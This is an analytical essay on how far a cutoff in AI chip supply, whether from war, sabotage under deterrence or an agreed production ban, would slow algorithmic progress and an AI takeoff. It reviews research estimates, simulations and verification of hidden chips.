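growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

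Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s was constant too. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45. At that value, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37 percent. Doubling both training and experimental compute lengthens it by about 85 percent, once researchers have found the better methods that the extra experiments make possible.

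In this model, a lab that falls behind in compute also falls behind in methods. A delay of 15 to 21 months in compute would eventually delay capability by the same amount, but this would take time because a lab with a fixed number of chips can still run experiments. For illustration, if λ and β are both 1 and efficiency was growing 3.5 times a year when compute stopped growing, efficiency would reach 2.25 times its starting level after one year and 3.5 times after two, compared with about 12 times after two years on the old trend.

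The model rules out a software-only takeoff by assumption. Extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference because compute is the only limit on the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. They also tried a version that includes human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6 times a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut growth in time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. But it doesn't allow for a sudden increase in AI labor.

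### The Llama and Qwen test

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If s is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with the same slope for each family.

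A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of data, which isn't the best use of compute. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent.

This evidence is limited because it covers only two model families, and most of the time horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. The test also examines only the link between training compute and capability. It can't show whether algorithmic progress needs more compute, the assumption that matters most for a chip cutoff.

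Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay AI completing month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. The delays would be longer if the largest models fell below the trend because of diminishing returns to compute. Week-long tasks would then be delayed by seven years instead of two.

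### Measurements from 2026

Time horizons have grown much faster than this forecast assumed. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and noted that the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), these results showed recent models finishing tasks that take a person about a work week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months.

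A month is about four work weeks, so going from week-long to month-long tasks takes two more doublings. At the current pace, AI would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute starts. The 2033 date therefore already looks far too late for this milestone. This doesn't show that a compute slowdown wouldn't hold back AI progress, because the current pace comes from a period when compute kept growing.

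The acceleration is more of a problem for the claim that capability and compute grow in proportion. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when they doubled every seven months. For compute to explain the change, its growth would have had to rise from, say, threefold a year to more than eightfold. The world's AI compute has been growing only 2.5- to 3-fold a year. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 probably isn't enough either, even allowing for cheaper chips.

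Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that more research labor has sped labs up roughly twofold without their running into a compute limit. Much of that labor comes from AI, according to METR's study of Anthropic, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Davidson thinks the speed-up rules out the view that compute already tightly limits progress, but not the view that it will do so a bit later. He also attributes some of the acceleration to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which made progress easier for a time.

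Time horizons are an imperfect measure, but the acceleration is probably real. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, because errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

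A tenfold increase in task length is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the steady growth underlying Whitfill and colleagues' model may therefore reflect the choice of tasks. Real work is harder still than benchmark tasks. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 80 percent reliability were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work.

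### Gains that grow with scale

A chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress in another way if better methods mostly help large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tries to explain an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most of the components saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate savings would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the components combined made it only 7.9 times as efficient.

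In the same study, tests of models of different sizes showed that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

A second improvement also became more valuable with scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data they used. The corrected balance, known as Chinchilla scaling, saves little compute in small models but more in large ones.

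For a training run at 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold to improvements that work equally well at any scale. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. For a small training run, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

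They conclude that limits on compute, including those from semiconductor supply chains, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This is plausible, but a chip cutoff wouldn't necessarily erase existing gains. A frontier lab that stopped receiving chips would still have a very large cluster and would keep every gain available at that scale. Small developers would be much worse off, since they never reach the scale at which the best methods yield their gains.

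The larger problem for a frontier lab would be finding the next method of this kind. Some methods may look unimpressive in a small test and show their value only at a scale nobody has tried yet. A lab with no new chips could still run tests at its current scale, but it might miss an idea that needs ten times as much compute.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends heavily on the baseline model. If a lab used the same modern Transformer design every year and only added compute, its efficiency would appear to improve by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The same lab would show no improvement relative to an ordinary Transformer. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from adding chips, and would stop if labs could no longer add them.

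The 88 percent figure relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Their estimate for 2023 applies to training runs with more than a million times the compute of the smallest runs they used to fit their curves. A small error in the slope would change the 352-fold figure a lot, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the gap between the slopes by 25 percent. They did not test improvements in training data or anything from after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

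### The compute needed to invent a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

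Many of these innovations needed little computation. The original Transformer needed a single machine with eight GPUs and about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although researchers sometimes needed many GPUs to test them.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or if they had been limited to the total number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very tight.

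The compute used to develop a typical innovation has been growing 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do that in under half an hour if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed. Adding a hundred failed experiments of the same size would bring the total to about two days. A halt in chip deliveries would therefore leave the leading labs far above any cap that Barnett considered. But if a lab's chip count stayed fixed and the trend continued, each innovation would take up nearly a hundred times as much of the lab's capacity five years later.

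These figures understate the total computing power that research takes. Barnett counted only reported experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to show that a method still works in a large model. He also could not include secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers who were short of chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

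Leading labs use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. Labs could draw on the other 90 percent in a shortage, but the size of that share also suggests that they consider experiments very valuable.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. Barnett estimated the compute needed to invent a method, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated the compute needed to get the most out of it. The Transformer fits both accounts. Researchers invented it on eight GPUs, and its advantage grew enormously as labs trained larger models.

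Barnett estimates that the experiments behind Chinchilla scaling took about 10^23 operations, roughly 2,600 times as many as those behind the Transformer. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the Transformer but blocked Chinchilla scaling, the other scale-dependent advance. This is a small sample, but it suggests that large experiments matter most when the discovery is about large models.

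Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight, but half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the gain in efficiency or very little of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer contributed far more than all the other changes combined, so removing many minor innovations from a list that includes it could leave most of the progress intact.

The studies disagree about how a chip cutoff would affect future discoveries. Labs could find the next big advance with the chips they already have if, like the Transformer, it shows some benefit in small tests, but not if it works only beyond the current scale. Two past examples are too few to tell which is more likely. Algorithmic progress probably wouldn't stop soon after a cutoff, because labs already have a huge stock of chips, but it would probably slow eventually, because experiments need more and more computing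 power.

### Progress with fixed compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast models would improve if training compute stayed the same. Models soon reach the top score on individual benchmarks, which makes each one a poor guide to long trends. The paper therefore puts 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale, linking the benchmarks through models that had taken several of the same tests.

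The study first compared different sizes of Llama within the same generation to find how much extra compute raises capability when methods stay the same. It then attributed the rest of the improvement among frontier models to algorithmic progress. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The plausible range is very wide, from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because results differed so much across the three Llama generations. Two of them imply four- or fivefold progress a year, and the third implies about twentyfold.

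On one scale of model capability, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and algorithmic progress alone would have added about 0.3. So freezing training compute would slow progress by a little under half if researchers kept finding better methods at the same rate.

The calculation takes algorithmic progress as given, so it can't show whether researchers would keep up that rate. It also assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues note that the true rate might be faster for large models than for small ones, but they had too little data to test this. Their study therefore neither supports nor contradicts Gundlach and colleagues' finding about scale.

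A more recent study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), gives algorithms a smaller role at the frontier. It finds that training compute for the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods shared across the industry were worth only as much as a 7.5- to 11-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the combined gain, compared with slightly more than half in Ho and colleagues' estimate. If the lower share is right, a chip shortage would hurt frontier progress considerably more than the earlier estimate implies.

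*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also finds that algorithms contributed more to progress in small models. It looks for the smallest model that can reach a fixed score, so most of the improvement has to come from better methods. It doesn't test whether a particular method works better with more compute, so its finding need not conflict with that of Gundlach and colleagues, even though the two sound like opposites.

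### Chips, researchers and ideas grew together

All these estimates share a weakness. The possible causes of progress have grown steadily at the same time, so it is very hard to tell which of them was responsible. Compute for the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, by estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and efficiency roughly tripled.

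For example, suppose efficiency triples in the same year that experimental compute triples. The extra experiments may have produced the better methods, in which case freezing compute would eventually stop most algorithmic progress. Alternatively, a larger staff may have produced the methods and used the extra chips only because they were available. Past data would look almost the same in both cases. Either account could also explain why the innovations on Barnett's list took increasing amounts of compute to develop.

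Whitfill et al. and Ho et al. compared models of the same generation, which separates the effect of training compute from the effect of methods but doesn't show where the methods came from. Chinese labs have succeeded with far fewer chips, but they can copy methods that others discovered, so their success doesn't settle how much AI progress depends on more chips.

Researchers have also tried to measure directly whether labor can replace experimental compute. One study used changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its results as inconclusive. They suggest that labs could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

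The acceleration of 2026 is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment, because research labor grew much faster than before while compute grew at its usual rate. It suggests that extra labor can speed up progress when compute keeps growing at that rate. In a chip cutoff, labs would have to rely on extra labor while compute hardly grew, and no frontier lab has yet been in that position.

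## Models of how far a chip cutoff would delay AI takeoff

A takeoff would begin when AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement, possibly until it was far better than people at almost everything. In the main simulation of this question, even very large chip losses delay the end of a takeoff by only about one to five years. The delay is longest if chip production fails well before takeoff and shortest if it fails partway through. The simulation assumes that AI can keep finding better algorithms with a limited number of chips, but nobody knows whether it can.

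### The deterrence argument

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, argued that states would not let a rival build superintelligence alone. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, and the first state to control it might be able to dominate the rest. The three expected that threatened states would disable the rival's project, covertly or by force, and that fear of this would discourage anyone from racing ahead. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

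The threat works only if disabling a project would delay the leader a lot. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, questions in *Refining MAIM* whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. It also objects that states have no clear line they could watch for a rival to cross.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of each step in the argument for the case where the United States leads and China responds. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then act and set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The second step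 assumes that China's action would cause the delay, so the 25 percent is not independent evidence that disruption works.

How long a delay must be to change which country leads depends on how close the rival is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and thinks the runner-up would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A two-year delay that hit only the leader would therefore probably let the runner-up overtake it. Losing Taiwan's factories would hit both the United States and China, because Chinese labs also depend heavily on chips made there, so it is a weaker threat for China to use.

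In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the leader would gain so much. AI has improved fairly gradually, so the lead might stay at a few months, and China might be able to steal the finished model. If so, China would have much less reason to start a conflict over it.

### A simulation of lost compute

The most detailed estimate of the delay comes from a simulation of attacks on American and Chinese AI compute. Its author, whom Delaney mentored, first set the effective compute needed for two milestones, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. The author then used forecasts of chip supply to project each country's compute, with China's share of the world total falling from about 14 percent to 9 percent. A model from the AI Futures Project estimated how quickly that compute would produce better algorithms. To simulate an attack, the author removed some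 of the compute and measured how much later each country reached the milestones.

| What the country loses | Effect on its progress |
| --- | --- |
| 50–90% of installed chips, once | Very little delay |
| Over 90% of new chip production, for years | Longest delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the loss comes early |
| Both | About the same longest delay, but a late loss still matters |
| Both, plus 90% of the new chips that still arrive | Much longer delay |

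Losing installed chips caused little delay because new chips soon outnumbered them, as in the chip-stock calculation for Taiwan. Losing production caused a much longer delay, but only if it happened early. By the time AI is visibly close to automating research, a country already has most of the chips it needs to finish automating it. A country that has also lost its installed chips must rely on new ones, so a production cut remains effective for longer.

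Disruptions in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years in any scenario. The author concluded that attacks on compute could delay a determined country but not stop it.

A rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar answer. It equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that received no new chips for two and a half years would end up with about a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. A complete halt of that length would therefore set its AI back one to two years.

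### Concentrating compute in one lab

A country can offset much of the loss by giving its remaining chips to one lab. In the simulation, the government gives the leading lab 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and of all later deliveries. The lab stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. These steps nearly cancel the delay from losing both installed chips and chip production. When only production is lost, the leading lab could end up with more compute than it would have had without the disruption.

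The gain is so large because a leading lab normally has only a small part of its country's compute. OpenAI had about 15 percent of American AI compute at the end of 2025, if the United States had three-quarters of the world total. The simulation's author assumed that customers would normally take 37 percent of the leading lab's compute. A lab with 15 percent of the country's compute would then have 9.5 percent for research before the disruption and 90 percent of whatever survived afterward. The country could lose 89 percent of its chips without reducing the lab's research compute.

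This reserve is shrinking, though, because the leading labs' share is growing. By the same calculation, a lab that already had 40 percent of its country's compute could make up for a 72 percent loss.

Governments would also find this harder in practice. Chips scattered across many data centers can run experiments, but they are difficult to combine in one big training run. A lab that uses Nvidia's chips would have to adapt its software to run on Google's. The government would have to take AI away from banks, hospitals and perhaps parts of its own military during a crisis.

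The offset also counts only if the government would not have concentrated compute without the disruption. A government that took superintelligence seriously might concentrate compute before any disruption, to win the race or to keep control of the technology. It would then have no reserve left, and losing chips would delay it by the full amount.

### How far the simulation's assumptions hold

The simulation's author assumed that a country under attack would keep building data centers on schedule, whatever the cost. Private investors and insurers would probably be much more cautious, so the government would have to pay. If compute normally grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a country that lost 90 percent of its installed chips and then bought only half the new ones it had planned would be about 11 months behind in compute after two years. If it bought all of them, it would be nine weeks behind.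 The finding that installed chips hardly matter therefore depends on somebody continuing to pay for new ones.

The country also has to keep racing. If it agreed to slow down, which Delaney thinks is slightly more likely than not, the delay would depend on the terms of the agreement rather than on how many chips it had lost. But the simulation's author suggests that a blockade of Taiwan might instead frighten the US government into building up a single national AI project that it would otherwise never have started.

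The author also assumed that better algorithms save the same share of compute at any scale. This probably makes the delays too short, since the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling both helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = compute × the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a lab's compute is stuck at 10 units. Raising algorithmic efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising efficiency further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the lab gets more chips. If AI worked like this, a long enough chip shortage would stop progress, and the delay could last as long as the shortage.

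Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a shortage would be this severe. Labs may have found so many methods that suit large training runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If they expected it to stay fixed, they would look harder for methods that improve small runs, as university researchers already do. The change would take time, but it could keep progress from stopping completely.

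The three-year limit depends most on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research even when compute is scarce. The simulation's author says states could not hold off superintelligence indefinitely while this feedback continues. Without it, the delay could be much longer.

### When AI can speed itself up without more chips

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI can do more of the research that finds better algorithms. In a software-only takeoff, this loop would keep accelerating even if the number of chips stayed fixed. But each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so the loop can keep accelerating only if AI's usefulness for research grows fast enough to compensate.

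Cunningham and colleagues work out when it does. With chips and human staff held constant, progress accelerates by itself if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each of these is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another. The paper estimates the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. It measures capability with Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, and finds that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have met that threshold if it made Anthropic's research about 15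 percent more productive.

The real effect has probably been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high.

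Even a 9 percent boost to research effort per point would make a big difference in a chip cutoff. Suppose that doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery, and that algorithms twice as efficient are twice as hard to improve further. By the time efficiency had risen tenfold, progress would slow to a tenth of its starting rate if research effort stayed constant. If AI added 9 percent to research effort per point, progress would slow to a little over a third of its starting rate. At around 15 percent per point, it would not slow.

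The effect also seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. AI may therefore have passed the 15 percent threshold by December 2026, or may do so soon.

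A cutoff would weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because automated researchers run on the same chips they need for experiments. They also run out of easy discoveries. When METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers' returns diminished much more slowly.

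AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each take half of a lab's compute and AI can improve only one, even eliminating that step would at most double the lab's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think such imbalances are likely to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

AI can also speed up its own progress by earning money to buy more chips. A cutoff would break this loop, which would stall a takeoff that depended on buying more chips but only slow one that could run on better algorithms alone.

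### A cutoff before and during takeoff

Gan's model of a takeoff gives a sense of how much the timing of a cutoff could matter. The takeoff starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take 18 months at full speed. In Gan's model:

speed of progress ∝ research productivity of the current AI × √(compute used for research)

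AI is ten times as productive at research by the end of the takeoff as at the start, given the same compute. The lab's compute doubles every six months. Half of it goes to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

The equation also shows what happens if compute permanently stops growing, although Gan does not model a chip cutoff. In the last column, the lab responds by moving all the compute that serves its customers into capability research.

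| When compute stops growing | Length of takeoff | Length if the lab drops its customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 18 months | – |
| 6 months before takeoff | 45 months | 32 months |
| At the start | 32 months | 23 months |
| 6 months in | 23 months | 19 months |
| 12 months in | 19 months | 17 months |

Stopping compute growth six months before takeoff begins lengthens takeoff by more than two years, not counting any delay to its start. Stopping growth a year into takeoff lengthens it by about one month. A lab that also stopped serving customers at that point would finish slightly ahead of schedule. Similarly, in the simulation, a disruption can leave the leading lab with more research compute.

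The exact figures deserve little weight because Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The figures also depend heavily on the square root. If the speed of progress were proportional to compute, stopping compute growth at the start would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to about five years. The equation also assumes that AI can keep getting better at research without more compute, so a software-only takeoff is possible from the outset. Such a takeoff is impossible in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where even a late cutoff would slow progress sharply.

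An early cutoff would still delay takeoff more than a late one, unless AI progress depends almost entirely on new chips. This is a problem for deterrence, because a government would have the strongest reason to disrupt a rival's AI once a takeoff was clearly under way, and by then losing chip production might delay it by only a few months.

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI and might come well before a takeoff. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that AI forecasters rarely say whether they have allowed for this. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts do not mention a conflict, so the more likely a war is, the later their takeoff dates should be.

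### Progress after supply returns

Some critics of slowing AI worry that doing so would lead to faster progress later. A lab that paused its research for a year would keep receiving chips. In Gan's model, its compute would quadruple during the pause, so it could then progress at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would progress faster. A chip cutoff does not build up unused compute, so it leaves less room for progress to speed up afterward.

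Progress could still speed up for a while when the factories reopened. Suppose deliveries fall by 90 percent for two years and then return to the level originally planned for the second year. If the world's compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 3.4-fold in the first year after deliveries recovered. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled that year, effective compute would grow about tenfold, compared with 7.5-fold in a normal year. AI would progress about 16 percent faster than usual but remain well behind where it would have been without the cutoff. If the factories had to be rebuilt, new chips would arrive too slowly to produce this small rebound.

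The algorithms that labs developed during the shortage could matter more. Researchers would have looked for methods that do more with small training runs, and some of those methods would presumably work in large runs too, so AI might eventually become more advanced than it would have been without the shortage. This seems unlikely, because labs already have good reasons to look for such methods, and researchers short of chips would probably find less overall.

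More worryingly, labs could accumulate methods that they couldn't yet use. In the extreme formula above, a lab with 10 units of compute and an algorithmic efficiency of 1,000 has a capability of 100. Increasing its compute to 100 units would raise its capability to 10,000, a hundredfold gain from ten times the chips. But a large hidden store of such methods is improbable because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a lab short of compute would have little incentive to invent them and no way to check that they worked. Labs might still have a few promising ideas that they need more compute to test.

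The timing could be dangerous even if the rebound were small. A shortage might hold AI just short of the point where it could automate research. When supply returned, there would be chips to run both the automated researchers and their experiments. The takeoff could then start abruptly, leaving less time to test each new model.

### The drawbacks of hostile disruption

A delay gained by force would probably do less for safety than an agreed delay of the same length. The attacked state would have reason to move its AI projects into protected facilities, put them under military control and develop whatever capabilities would defeat the attacker, and the simulation's author expects it to do all three. Outside researchers would then find it much harder to tell whether its AI was safe.

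Escalation is the more immediate danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as states protect their AI projects better, the projects may become very resistant to covert sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes between nuclear powers. The paper adds that attacks on compute could not prevent some advances in AI, because they don't depend on large clusters of chips. Delaney also considers whether China would start with limited actions that left time to negotiate. This would make a large war less likely but also give the United States time to protect its compute.

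Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the strategy against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their case doesn't require disruption to stop a rival permanently. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that states could use the threat of disruption as leverage to make each other's AI projects more transparent. For example, an AI could inspect a rival's code and report only whether the code complied with an agreement. A threatened delay of a year or two might be enough to bring a government into talks about transparency.

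### An agreed reduction of chip production

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, wants governments to jointly dismantle the AI chip supply chain by closing the most advanced chip factories, buying back existing AI chips, compensating the companies and checking that nobody restarts production. Krueger argues that the United States and its allies could do this fairly easily if they wanted to, because they control nearly all the important steps in the supply chain. Dismantling it would become harder each year as more chips accumulated and more countries learned to make them.

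An agreement could cover installed chips as well as new ones, and participating governments would have no reason to respond by giving all their compute to one lab. The agreement could therefore last much longer than a hostile cutoff. Some people in the AI safety community guess that tight limits on compute would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

Whether that is plausible depends on how heavily algorithmic progress relies on chips. Suppose governments stopped production but left existing chips in place, and a tenth of them failed each year. About a third would still work after ten years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year regardless, effective compute would grow about 20,000-fold over the decade, equal to five years of normal progress. If efficiency instead improved only through experiments on the surviving chips, and became harder to improve as above, effective compute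 would grow less than threefold, equal to about six months of normal progress. A software-only takeoff would bring superintelligence much sooner than either calculation implies, so a production ban would be safer if governments also collected most of the existing chips.

Krueger thinks consumers would lose little, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. He underestimates the loss, because closing the most advanced factories would mostly hurt products other than AI chips. Governments could avoid much of this harm by limiting advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which have few uses outside AI.

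Other proposals would limit how people use chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI suggest that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research, while keeping today's AI available. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan to slow AI development without stopping it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

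The plan allows chip production to continue under a tradable limit on compute. It tries to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because governments can count chips but can't easily stop ideas from spreading. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

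The proposals also differ in what would happen if an agreement collapsed. If the factories were still running and data centers were full of chips, countries could start racing again immediately. Under Krueger's plan, they would have dismantled the factories and would first have to spend several years rebuilding them. That delay is a large advantage if governments expect the agreement to fail eventually. It is also a reason for them not to sign, because they would give up something valuable before they knew whether their rivals would comply.

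### Secret chips

Any agreement has to deal with cheating. AI chips are easier to monitor than most technologies, because few factories make them and most are in large data centers that use a lot of power. In an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in data centers large enough for governments to declare and inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

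The remaining 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still be 300,000, nearly four times the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger. Probably no single group would control all of them, but a government might collect a large part.

Ordinary computers are a much less practical way to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly link that many.

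Secret chips matter more when everyone else has fewer. A hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs would matter little if projects operating openly used tens of millions, but it could be the most powerful AI project in the world if other countries had given up their AI chips. A total ban therefore needs stricter inspection than a limit on growth, even though it would leave fewer chips to inspect.

A secret project would still need better algorithms to make up for its lack of compute. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs on much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. But under a ban that lasted decades, a secret project could make up for its lack of compute through many small improvements. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* credits the AI Futures Project's plan with unusual rigor about things that inspectors can count. Inspectors can count chips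 and data centers, but they would find it much harder to tell how much a hidden team had improved its algorithms, and so how few chips it still needed.
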